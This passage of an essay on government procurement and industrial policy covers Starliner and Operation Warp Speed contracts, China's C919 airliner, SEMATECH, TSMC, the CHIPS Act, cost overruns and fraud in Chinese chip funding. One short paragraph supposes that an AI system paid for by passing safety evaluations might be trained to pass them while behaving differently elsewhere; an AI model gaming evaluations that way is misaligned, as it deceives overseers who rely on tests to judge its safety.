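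By October 2024 Boeing had recorded losses of about $1.85 billion on Starliner, mostly because of delays and the cost of extra testing, according to SpaceNews. Futurism reports that the total later passed $2 billion. That is roughly half of what NASA agreed to pay, and under a cost-plus contract NASA would have borne most of it. In *Boeing must foot the bill to get Starliner certified for manned flights*, the blogger Zimmerman quotes a 2026 audit whose first recommendation is that NASA defer payments to Boeing as the contract allows. NASA had much less money to withhold from Bechtel.

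A fixed price did not ensure good work from Boeing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, listed contract management and oversight among the causes of the thruster failures. A fixed price can also make it harder for the sponsor to insist on safety. *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* (Turner, 2026) draws this conclusion from an audit of the companies building NASA's lunar landers. NASA could track the companies' milestones well but had little leverage in technical disputes about crew safety, including one with SpaceX over manual control.

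The contracts should not get all the credit for the difference between Commercial Crew and Artemis. Flying to a space station in low orbit is easier than flying to the Moon, and NASA chose fixed prices for the job that engineers understood better. Commercial Crew also has no official cost or schedule baseline, so GAO cannot calculate an overrun for it. The lunar landers are a better comparison, because they are new and difficult and NASA is buying them at fixed prices. So far, fixed prices have protected the landers' budget much better than their schedule. SpaceX lost three Starship spacecraft in test flights in 2025 and a fourth on the ground, and it is more than a year behind on important steps. In early 2026 the lander project was still within its $4.9 billion baseline, although NASA was reviewing both cost and schedule.

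Boeing's military work shows that a fixed-price contract can lose a company money for years. Its defence unit lost nearly $5 billion in 2024, much of it on fixed-price programmes, according to Defense One's *Boeing's defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025). Boeing has lost more than $8 billion on the KC-46, an aerial refuelling plane. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the deal "a bad contract for the last decade" in Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026). But the Air Force has decided to buy more of the planes without inviting other bidders, and Boeing intends to charge a price that covers its costs.

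Something similar happened with the living module for the lunar space station. NASA chose Northrop Grumman without a competition and in 2021 gave it a fixed-price contract, before it had fully defined what the station needed. Three years later NASA switched to cost-plus, saying that a fixed price was hard to administer for a development project, and the contract's value rose from $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. With Starliner, by contrast, NASA already had SpaceX to fly its crews and could leave Boeing with its losses. In July 2026 Ortberg told investors that Boeing had more to do on Starliner than on any other programme to avoid further charges, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The government can probably hold a supplier to a fixed price only to the extent that it can manage without that supplier.

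### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its defence and health departments, on 15 May 2020. It aimed for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Officials could not know which vaccine would work, so they backed six. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) lists their criteria: promising early data, the ability to start large final trials between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021.

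They also chose three types of vaccine. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making the virus's spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Janssen and AstraZeneca put those instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself. No licensed vaccine had used messenger RNA or a carrier virus of that kind, but both looked quick to adapt and manufacture, while the protein method had a long record.

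Variety matters because similar vaccines tend to fail for similar reasons. If each of the six had a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 88 per cent if their outcomes were independent, but only 30 per cent if they all succeeded or failed together.

Vaccine makers normally finish each stage of development before paying for the next, because the results show whether the next stage is worth the money. This saves money but takes longer. Warp Speed paid firms to build up production during trials, accepting that the doses might have to be thrown away. This put money at risk, but doses in storage could not hurt patients. All six firms still tested their vaccines on small groups before starting large trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had to authorise a vaccine before the public could have it.

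The table below uses the contract terms in GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Each order was for 100 million doses.

| Company | First production order | When the government paid | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95bn, July 2020 | on delivery, after authorisation | authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2bn, August 2020 | at milestones | authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1bn, August 2020 | at milestones | authorised 27 February 2021 |
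| AstraZeneca | $1.2bn, October 2020 | at milestones | first large-trial results, not authorised |
| Novavax | $1.6bn, July 2020 | at milestones | large US trial still running |
| Sanofi | $1.8bn, July 2020 | at milestones | still in mid-stage trials |

Pfizer's contract was almost a pure advance purchase. The company paid for its own development and would have received nothing if the FDA had rejected its vaccine. Moderna, a much smaller company, needed money during development, which the government would have lost if the vaccine had failed. It received $430 million in April 2020, mainly for trials, then a fixed price of $12.25 a dose, plus a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January. Spread over the first 100 million doses, the development money adds $4.30 a dose, bringing the total with the bonus to $19.55, almost the same as Pfizer's $19.50. The match is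 partly luck, and Moderna's later doses cost only $16.50, but it suggests that Pfizer's higher price included payment for the risk it took.

Milestone payments also gave the government information and some control. The five companies other than Pfizer let officials into their factories and agreed to license their vaccines to another manufacturer if they went bankrupt or decided to stop production. Quality problems or price increases alone did not allow the government to use this right. Officials told GAO that they could not get the same right from Pfizer because the government had not helped to develop its vaccine.

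The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. More than half the value of the first orders for the six vaccines, $4.6 billion out of $8.75 billion, went to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines had not been authorised in the United States by then. Not all of that money was necessarily lost, since the government could end the contracts and pay only for work done. It had backed six vaccines to allow for some failures.

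Warp Speed got its first doses on time, less than a year after scientists read the virus's genetic code, and the first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in trials. Producing enough doses took longer. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to supply by the end of March. Factories waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. Officials put the vaccine makers' orders ahead of other customers' and arranged to lend 16 military staff as quality inspectors.

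Economists agree that the vaccines were worth far more than they cost, but their estimates vary widely. In *The Value of Medical Innovation in the Fight Against COVID-19*, Philipson, Fendrick and colleagues (2025) estimate that vaccines and treatments together saved about 99,900 American lives between April 2021 and March 2022. They value the health gains at $371.6 billion and the extra economic activity at $933.1 billion. In *Quantifying the Economic and Health Benefits from Rapid-Development COVID-19 Vaccines and Boosters* (2024), the Progressive Policy Institute estimates that 2.9 million American deaths were averted by May 2023. Agrawal and Whaley (2023) estimate only 2.4 million across 141 countries, though probably over a shorter period.

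Much of the gap comes from the counterfactuals. Philipson and colleagues assume that without the new medicines people would have kept dying at the rate of late 2020. That rate is probably too low, because more infectious variants arrived later. They also credit the medicines with all of the economic recovery, which is surely too generous. The Progressive Policy Institute assumes that no vaccine ever succeeded.

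None of these figures measures the effect of Warp Speed itself, because companies would have developed vaccines without it. The programme's contribution was to deliver them sooner and in larger numbers. Conversable Economist's *Lives Saved from Vaccination* (2021) suggests that it may have had the best ratio of benefits to costs of any government programme in history. A rough calculation makes that plausible. Philipson and colleagues' estimate of the health gains comes to about $1 billion a day, so Warp Speed would have repaid its $20 billion if it brought vaccines forward by three weeks. Pfizer's success is weak evidence that it did, because Pfizer took no development money, though it had a guaranteed buyer. The case is stronger for Moderna, which needed the government's payments to keep going at that speed.

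### What a fixed price can buy

Fixed prices and advance purchases work when both sides can agree in advance on an acceptance test and someone other than the developer decides whether the product has passed. Vaccines fit well because a large trial compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the FDA judges the result. Capsules fit fairly well because NASA can refuse to certify one, as it has with Starliner. The living module fitted badly because NASA kept changing what it wanted. Basic research does not fit at all, since nobody can describe the result beforehand. Governments have to pay for that kind of work through grants or by repaying costs.

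The firm also has a reason to deliver only what the test covers. Warp Speed's contracts paid for doses, and vaccinating people was a separate job that started badly, partly because states often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when. Even a good test can miss rare harms. In April 2021, regulators recommended a pause in the use of Janssen's vaccine after six reported cases of an unusual blood clot.

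Alignment currently has no agreed acceptance test. A government could offer a fixed price for an AI system that passes a particular set of safety evaluations, but the developer would then have a strong reason to train the system to pass those evaluations, even if it behaved differently elsewhere.

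## Choosing who builds: one national firm or several rivals

NASA could leave Boeing with its losses on Starliner because SpaceX was able to fly the same astronauts. Few sponsors have a second supplier like that unless they have paid for one. Officials therefore have to decide early whether to fund a national champion, a single firm that the state backs to lead an industry, or divide the money among rivals.

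### Scale against insurance

The main argument for a single firm is that two firms would pay for the same development twice. *The Turning Point*, a history of Chinese industrial policy from 2006 to 2013, gives an estimated budget of 200 billion yuan for the C919, China's large airliner. If one company sold 1,000 of the planes, it would need to recover 200 million yuan on each. If two companies each spent that much on their own plane and split the same sales evenly, they would need to recover 400 million yuan per plane.

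Firms' costs also fall with practice. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that the cost of making a memory chip fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's total output doubled. Suppose one firm has made 400 million chips, while in another country four rivals have made 100 million each. The single firm is two doublings ahead, so its chips cost 36 per cent less to make. But firms also learn from each other, for example by hiring each other's engineers. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own. Each rival then has experience equivalent to making 200 million chips, and the single firm's cost advantage shrinks to 20 per cent.

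Rival firms help the sponsor judge what each one tells it. When a sole supplier asks for two more years, the sponsor has little to check the request against. A second firm's progress shows what is possible, and the risk of losing orders to each other gives both firms a reason to control costs. Rivals also protect the sponsor against failure, as Operation Warp Speed's six vaccine candidates did, but only if they don't all depend on the same thing.

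### China's C919

China chose a single firm for its airliner after decades of failure. Aboulafia (2025) traces the attempts back to the Y-10 in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The Y-10 was a copy of the Boeing 707 that first flew in 1980, and the government cancelled it after two prototypes. A Shanghai factory later built 35 MD-80 jets under licence from the American company McDonnell Douglas, but Chinese airlines refused to buy five of them, which went to the American airline TWA. Two joint projects with Airbus in the 1990s also failed.

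Zhu Rongji, China's premier until 2003, ended state projects in large airliners, chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors. The 2006 science plan brought back all three, with more money than before, among its sixteen megaprojects. The published plan covered the megaprojects on only one of its 39 pages. The science ministry was meant to coordinate them with a staff of five, while twelve ministries and several other bodies managed them. Spending on all the projects rose from 6 billion yuan in 2008 to 33 billion in 2009, when the government sped them up as part of its response to the financial crisis.

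The government ran space exploration as one integrated programme and funded advanced chips and software through contracts with many companies and institutes. For the airliner, it created the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC) in May 2008. The shareholders included the central government, the Shanghai government, the state aircraft maker AVIC and a state aluminium company. A company would have a clearer commercial goal than a ministry. The choice of one firm was also partly a political compromise, because joint ownership would settle disputes among the regions and state firms that wanted the work.

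In 2007 the government expected COMAC's airliner to reach customers in 2020, and it later moved the date up to 2016. China Eastern Airlines received the first one in December 2022 and began flying passengers on it in May 2023. The plane's specifications are respectable. Aboulafia calculates that it weighs 638 pounds per passenger, against 618 for its closest rival, the Airbus A320neo, though it cannot fly as far. COMAC's first jet, the smaller C909, compares less well, at 705 pounds per passenger against 619 for its nearest competitor.

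Chinese suppliers make most of the C919's body, but the engines and flight electronics come from Western companies. CFM, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran, makes the plane's LEAP-1C engines. As with high-speed trains, China required foreign suppliers to form joint ventures and share their know-how. Aboulafia suspects that this made the plane worse, because suppliers who feared training a competitor would have withheld their newest equipment, but concedes that there is no clear proof. The terms certainly narrowed COMAC's choice to suppliers who would accept them, and the engine makers refused to share anything important.

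In May 2025 the United States showed how much this mattered by suspending engine sales to COMAC. Free Malaysia Today's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker Comac* (2025) quotes the US commerce department as saying that it had suspended some export licences while it reviewed sales of strategic goods to China. According to ch-aviation's *US to lift restrictions on engine exports to COMAC*, the move was retaliation for China's limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many high-tech products. FlightGlobal's *USA lifts prohibition of GE Aerospace and CFM engines to China* reports that GE Aerospace confirmed the ban had ended after several weeks. Three months before the suspension, Aboulafia had advised the commission to let American suppliers keep working with COMAC, arguing that a ban would push China towards European suppliers or its own and lose the United States its leverage.

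COMAC first planned to deliver 75 C919s in 2025, reportedly cut that target to 25, and delivered 15, according to Chen Chuanren's *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target*. A few weeks without engines cannot explain a gap of 60 planes. A COMAC source interviewed in Frank Chen's *Maker of China's C919 jet weighs supply chain weaknesses amid delivery delays* blamed a shortage of workers as well as foreign suppliers. The company aimed to deliver about 28 planes in 2026. By the end of September it had delivered 11, which brought the total to 43, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026). To reach 28, it needed to deliver more planes in three months than in all of 2025. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, published in December, reports that the company's deliveries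 across all models fell 35 per cent, and links the fall to trade tensions that restricted supplies of Western engines and electronics. Airbus, by comparison, delivered 766 jets in 2024.

The C919s that airlines do have seem to work well. Global Times, a state newspaper, cites an industry data firm's finding that each one makes 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for an A320.

China's own engine, the CJ-1000A, was supposed to enter service in 2020. Its first design relied heavily on Western suppliers, so the engineers started again with an all-Chinese version. Yu (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* ("The C919 is a step closer to a home-made engine"), reports that the engine has now passed most of its tests and that Chinese regulators may certify it in 2027 or 2028. Its makers want it to use 7 per cent less fuel than the LEAP-1C. Regulators will then have to approve the C919 again with the new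 engine, because the change affects the loads on the wing and the flight controls.

That makes foreign sales harder. Most countries want a major regulator to approve a plane before their airlines fly it, and Business Recorder reports that leasing companies outside China have asked for European approval before they will consider the C919. In April 2025 the head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency said approval would take another three to six years. By July 2026 the agency's pilots had nearly finished their test flights and had found "no major hardware risks", according to two sources in Frank Chen's *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (2026). The flights are part of the third of four steps. The agency is testing the version with the Western engine, so a C919 with the Chinese one would presumably need a further European approval. COMAC may have to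 choose between the Western engine, which would make foreign airlines more likely to trust the plane, and the Chinese one, which would prevent Washington from grounding it.

China may also be using its market to press Europe to approve the C919 faster. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports that Airbus planes were reaching Chinese customers late, and that Europe's slow approval of the C919 was said to be the reason. Only Chinese airlines fly the C919 abroad. Wu's *Beyond Western Validation* (2026) records that the C909 is the only Comac plane foreign airlines have started using, with nine in Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam.

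A second Chinese planemaker might have helped with COMAC's slow production line, but it would not have solved the company's biggest problem, because it would have needed the same foreign engines. COMAC also faces less pressure from its customers than the makers of the MD-80 did. The government told its state-owned airlines to order COMAC's jets, which secured sales but removed one of the few outside checks on the product. Airbus still provides some competition by assembling A320s in Tianjin, but the government decides how many the airlines may buy.

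### Research shared by rivals: Japan and SEMATECH

Japan's VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, combined the two approaches. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means packing many thousands of transistors onto one chip. The trade ministry brought together five competitors: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project cost roughly 70 billion yen, about two fifths of it from government loans that the companies had to repay only if they made money from the results. About a hundred of their researchers worked in one joint laboratory on problems all five faced, such as printing finer patterns on silicon. But most of the money went to the companies' own laboratories, where they designed memory chips to sell against each other.

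By the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips. The project probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because the companies were already strong, with American technology licences and a home market that the government had long protected. Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara's later comparison of many Japanese research consortia gives better evidence than one famous case. Consortia did best when they worked on basic research and when members had a lot to learn from each other. They did somewhat worse when the members were close competitors, who have good reason not to send their best people.

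American chipmakers, alarmed by Japan's success, set up a consortium of their own in 1987. Fourteen companies joined SEMATECH, and the Defense Department matched their contributions with about $100 million a year. Members at first expected to develop complete manufacturing processes together. But firms such as Intel and IBM did not want to reveal their best methods, so the consortium turned to improving the equipment made by American toolmakers, which members could safely share. It also did some work on cleaner manufacturing. Members went on competing over chip designs, their own factory methods and sales. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* describes a rule that gave them an advantage over other companies by letting them buy the new equipment six to nine months earlier.

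Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies neglect research whose benefits leak to competitors, and joining a consortium obliges them to do more of it. Members' research spending should then rise, and there is a case for public money. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the consortium mainly saves companies from duplicating research, so their spending should fall. Compared with other American chip companies, and allowing for differences between firms, their ages and the state of the industry each year, members cut their research spending by about $300 million a year.

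If the companies gave up only duplicated work, SEMATECH saved more than its whole budget. But members should be willing to pay for a consortium that saves them that much. In 1994 they decided to stop taking federal money after 1996, and the consortium continued without it.

The estimate is uncertain. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evaluations, describes the effect on research spending as small and only marginally statistically significant. Irwin and Klenow's results for profits, investment and productivity were much less informative. The members had also chosen to join, and big established firms may have had other reasons to slow their research. Tech Monitor reported that half the members said they were breaking even or seeing a return, which is hard to reconcile with savings three times as large as their contributions, unless a few companies made most of the gains. GAO auditors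 did give a favourable verdict in 1992.

American chipmakers regained the lead from Japan in the early 1990s, but it is unclear how much SEMATECH contributed. Intel's dominance in processors, Japan's recession and cheap Korean memory chips would all have helped even without it. The consortium later admitted foreign members, including Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* reports that Samsung, TSMC and Intel left in 2015, and that SEMATECH lost its independence that May.

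### Taiwan's state laboratory

Taiwan began without strong companies or technology of its own. In 1973 its government founded a laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which in 1976 licensed an ageing chipmaking process from the American company RCA. RCA trained several dozen Taiwanese engineers, who came home and built a pilot factory. ITRI turned the results over to new companies, the first of which, United Microelectronics (UMC), opened in 1980.

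In 1987 Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) spun off the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), with staff and a factory from the laboratory. The government put up nearly half the money, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter, along with technology licences. Morris Chang, who ran ITRI and had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, proposed that TSMC make chips for other companies and sell none of its own. Issues in Science and Technology's *New Challenges for U.S. Semiconductor Industry* explains that this appealed to design firms because they could avoid spending $2 billion or more on a factory. They could also hand over their designs without worrying that the manufacturer would become a rival.

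TSMC looks like a successful national champion because the state chose and funded it, but it also had to win orders from foreign customers who could go elsewhere. At home, it competed for years with UMC, which also became a contract manufacturer. ITRI, the laboratory that produced TSMC, also produced Vanguard, a memory-chip company, in 1994. Vanguard could not keep up with bigger rivals and switched to contract manufacturing. Both companies came from the same laboratory, government and pool of engineers, so ITRI's methods cannot fully explain TSMC's rise. TSMC's business model was new and had few competitors, which probably mattered a lot.

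### The CHIPS Act and the Intel stake

The United States resumed chip subsidies with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for factories and added a tax credit for investment. The commerce department spread the money widely. Its largest awards went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), the memory-chip maker Micron ($6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion), all payable as the companies reached construction and production milestones. These companies share very little with one another. The law did fund a national research centre similar to SEMATECH, but in August 2025 the department moved to take back $7.4 billion meant for the non-profit that ran it.

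In the same month the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, one of the competitors, by converting $8.9 billion of support that the company had not yet received, including $3.2 billion from a separate military programme. Intel got its remaining factory grants early, and the government dropped most of the milestones attached to them. The government also obtained the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up control of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them. Intel is not quite a national champion, because its rivals kept their grants. But the government now makes money if Intel takes customers from TSMC and Samsung, which it also pays to build in America.

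It is too early to evaluate the law properly because chip factories take years to build. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had campaigned for the law, and Boston Consulting Group forecast that America's share of the most advanced processor manufacturing would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 per cent by 2032. The evidence so far favours having several recipients. TSMC was making advanced chips in Arizona by early 2025, while Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 at the earliest. The subsidies would have achieved much less so far if the whole $39 billion had gone to Intel.

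### Does rivalry explain success?

The Chinese state backed both high-speed rail and carmaking, with different results. Chen and Tang, in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, credit the success of high-speed rail to the railway ministry. In 2005 the ministry took purchasing away from its local bureaus and became the only buyer. It then had three Chinese train makers compete for its orders, and refused to pay foreign suppliers if their Chinese partners had not mastered the technology. It got Siemens to lower the price of a train from 350 million yuan to 250 million, and the technology fee from €390 million to €80 million. Chen and Tang judge the petrol car industry a failure. It had many more competing makers, but ministries and local governments each looked after their own, and nobody could bargain for all of them.

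| Programme | Domestic rivals | Know-how from foreign leaders | Sales abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C919 | none | parts, but little engine know-how | none | in service, far below planned output |
| High-speed trains | three makers, one buyer | yes, as a condition of sale | modest | took over the home market |
| Petrol cars in China | many | little, despite joint ventures | few high-end cars | did not catch up |
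| Japanese memory chips | at least five | yes, through licences | large | led the world by the mid-1980s |
| TSMC | one at first | yes, from RCA and Philips | large | became the world's leading contract chipmaker |

The number of domestic rivals does not track the results. TSMC did very well with one domestic rival, and China's carmakers did badly with many. Aboulafia points out that no European country built a successful wide-body airliner alone, and that they succeeded only by pooling their resources in one company. That company, Airbus, had no significant European rival, but it had to compete with Boeing for every airline. Exports track the results better, because foreign customers have no obligation to buy from the company. High-speed trains are the exception, but in that case the railway ministry was itself a demanding customer.

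Access to foreign know-how fits best of all. In the learning example, suppose foreign firms have made 3 billion chips, and their experience spreads across borders as easily as it does at home, as Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. The single national firm now has experience equivalent to making 1.4 billion chips, against 1.2 billion for each of the four smaller rivals, so its cost advantage falls to about 5 per cent. If foreigners cut it off completely, its costs rise by half. A country therefore loses more than it gains if picking a champion drives away its foreign partners.

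The economist Pinelopi Goldberg and four co-authors reached a similar view in their 2024 paper, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. They found that government support had been vital to the chip industry in every major producing country. Their preliminary estimates suggest that firms learn less from their own production than people commonly believe, and that they learn a good deal from abroad, through licences, foreign investment and design firms that work closely with contract manufacturers. But companies decide what to share, and they or their governments can shut a country out, as has happened to China with advanced chips.

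Competition still matters, though the competitors can be foreign. Siemens cut its price because Japanese and French companies wanted the same order. The three makers of airliner engines all turned China down, so it could not use one company's offer to bargain with another.

Most of these programmes were also trying to catch up. A country that is behind can learn from the leaders' products that the job is possible and roughly what it should cost. A sponsor at the frontier has nobody to copy, so it has more need of a second firm to compare with the first. Without SpaceX, NASA would have had no way to tell how much of Starliner's delay was Boeing's fault.

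## Waste, fraud and the difficulty of stopping

A government that funds several rivals expects some of them to fail, and when they do, critics will say it wasted the money. People use the word "waste" for at least four things. A cost overrun is spending beyond the plan on something that gets built. Fraud is theft, or getting money by lying. Duplicated capacity means factories that work but make more than anyone wants to buy. The fourth is a failed bet that was worth making, such as Operation Warp Speed's spending on vaccines that came too late or not at all.

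A list of failures can't show whether a programme was a good bet. Suppose a government puts $1 billion into each of ten projects, and each has a 20 per cent chance of producing something worth $8 billion. On average two succeed, and the government gets $16 billion for its $10 billion. If the chance is only 10 per cent, it gets $8 billion on average and should not have started. An auditor would find about eight failures in the first case and nine in the second, and could hardly tell them apart. To judge the programme, the auditor would need to know what chance of success officials had reason to expect beforehand, which they seldom write down.

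### Overruns and the argument about them

Bent Flyvbjerg and a group based mainly at Oxford have the largest collection of evidence on overruns. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) compared estimated and final costs, adjusted for inflation, for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. The 97 aerospace projects ran 60 per cent over budget on average, compared with 1 per cent for solar farms. They attribute the gap to repetition. A solar farm is one small unit copied many times, so builders learn quickly and a mistake stays small, while a nuclear power station is close to a one-off.

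*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) uses an earlier version of the same database and also gives the share of projects that stayed within budget.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50 per cent over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |
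| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

IT and aerospace projects have similar average cost overruns for different reasons. Most IT projects finish within budget, but a few go far over. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the 18 per cent of IT projects that go more than half over budget do so by 447 per cent on average. Those projects alone would push the overall average to about 80 per cent, so the rest must come in slightly under budget on average. Aerospace projects routinely go over budget. A sponsor could allow for much of that by adding 60 per cent to the initial budget, though the project might then look too expensive to approve.

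Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this work in 2018, using the phrase "fake news". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The two sides disagree partly about the baseline. Suppose engineers first guess that a project will cost $100 million, the government approves it at $150 million, the contractor signs at $200 million and the final bill is $240 million. The overrun is 140, 60 or 20 per cent, depending on which of the earlier figures is the baseline. Flyvbjerg's group uses the figure at approval, and the critics prefer the contract. Approval is the better baseline for judging whether a government knew what it was agreeing to, but a poor one for measuring how well the contractor worked. The choice can make a large difference. NASA's late baseline for its launch tower, for example, hid most of the tower's cost growth.

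The critics also objected that the original sample, 258 transport projects, did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg's group had acknowledged this in 2002. It argues that actual overruns are probably larger, because organisations that keep good records tend to manage well, and managers with embarrassing figures keep them private. This is plausible for data from project owners but less convincing for data from auditors' reports, since auditors tend to examine troubled projects. The group found that its results held across different kinds of source, which partly eases this concern. The aerospace figures also rest on only 97 projects. Even if these were a random sample, the true share that went more than 50 per cent over budget could be anywhere from about 32 to 52 per cent.

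The deeper disagreement is about causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that estimates for those 258 projects did not improve over 70 years, though people making honest mistakes should have learned from them in that time. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) replies that the findings rest on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg's critics put more weight on complexity and on clients who change their minds. Both kinds of cause occur. On the adapter for NASA's Moon rocket, NASA's own changes added more than three times as much to the contract as the contractor's overruns did.

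### China's chip money

China's spending on chips includes all four kinds of waste. Blaugher and colleagues estimate that state-led investment from 2014 to 2024 came to more than $150 billion, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production under the CHIPS Act. Much of the Chinese money went into shares, so the government may get some of it back.

The best-known part of China's state funding for semiconductors is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 139 billion yuan in its first round from 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026). More than two thirds of its money went to chip manufacturers such as SMIC, China's largest.

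In July 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption body began investigating Ding Wenwu, who had run the fund. Investigations of six more senior figures followed (TechNode, 2023). The Party said that one of them, Lu Jun, the former head of the firm that manages the fund's assets, had taken bribes, embezzled money, and bought and decorated company properties for "personal enjoyment" (Cao, *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*). By early 2026 Lu and Ding were still awaiting trial, so no court had established how much the fund lost. The government still went ahead with a very large third round, which Fortune (2024) linked to recent successes by Chinese chipmakers and to American efforts to hold them back.

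Zhao Weiguo ran the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup. According to court figures reported in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025), he and an associate took state property worth 470 million yuan, and steering business to friends cost the state another 890 million. These sums are large, but Unigroup had assets of 298 billion yuan in 2019, more than 200 times the combined total. Debt did more damage to the group than theft. Zhao took out short-term loans to buy companies that would take years to earn back their price. When Tsinghua University began to withdraw its backing, lenders stopped buying Unigroup's bonds, and the group defaulted in November 2020.

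Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, is a much purer case of fraud. *Billion Dollar Heist*, by Qiu, Su and Boyd, translates an investigation by the Chinese business news site 36Kr. A man using a false name, with business cards from jobs that did not exist, persuaded a district government in Wuhan to found a chip company with his group in November 2017. The district paid 200 million yuan for a 10% stake. The founders promised 1.8 billion for the rest and paid nothing. They said they would start with very advanced chips, which no beginner could make, because a more advanced factory would be worth more. Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* reports that the district put in another 8 billion yuan in early 2019.

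Part of HSMC's operation was real. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, and more than 400 staff at generous salaries. Because of Chiang's reputation, the Dutch company ASML agreed to sell HSMC a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon. Few Chinese firms could get one. HSMC welcomed the machine with a ceremony in December 2019, although the factory's ceiling had been too low to get it in. A month later, HSMC mortgaged the machine for 580 million yuan. By then the main building contractor could not pay its workers, who stormed the district government's offices.

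HSMC was planned as an $18.5 billion project (Caixin, *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ*, 2020). City records show total investment of 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. 36Kr calculated that about 12.4 billion should have remained, but in July 2020 the company had little more than 10 million. The true gap may be smaller, because investment listed in official records is not always received as cash. HSMC never made a chip, and Zhang (2021), in *China's semiconductors*, found an empty campus and unfinished buildings.

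Officials in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing had been more careful, and the founder had already failed to win their backing. But a fraudster needs to persuade only one city. If each of five cities independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fraud, the chance that all five detect it is only 33 per cent. Wuhan's district was especially keen because a neighbouring district had backed Yangtze Memory, which became a successful memory-chip maker. ASML's inspectors rightly praised HSMC's engineers, but nobody had asked the inspectors to check the company's accounts.

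HSMC was not the only chipmaker to fail. Qiu and colleagues mention a $10 billion plant in Chengdu that closed in 2020 after two years and a $3 billion one in Nanjing that went bankrupt. Yet 29 Chinese cities attracted new chip projects in the first half of 2020. *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* predicts that opportunism by regions and companies will become harder to manage.

Duplicated capacity is harder to measure than fraud. Blaugher and colleagues report that China's capacity in older types of chip grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023. That doesn't prove there was a glut, because any country that gains market share has to build faster than demand grows. Suppose demand and world capacity had both grown by 30 per cent in those years. For China's share of world capacity to rise from 19 to 33 per cent, as it did, its capacity would still have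 had to grow by 126 per cent, or just over four times as fast as demand. Falling prices are better evidence of a glut, and Blaugher and colleagues already see them in parts of the market. They also cite a forecast that Chinese companies will build nearly half of the new capacity for these chips over the following three to five years.

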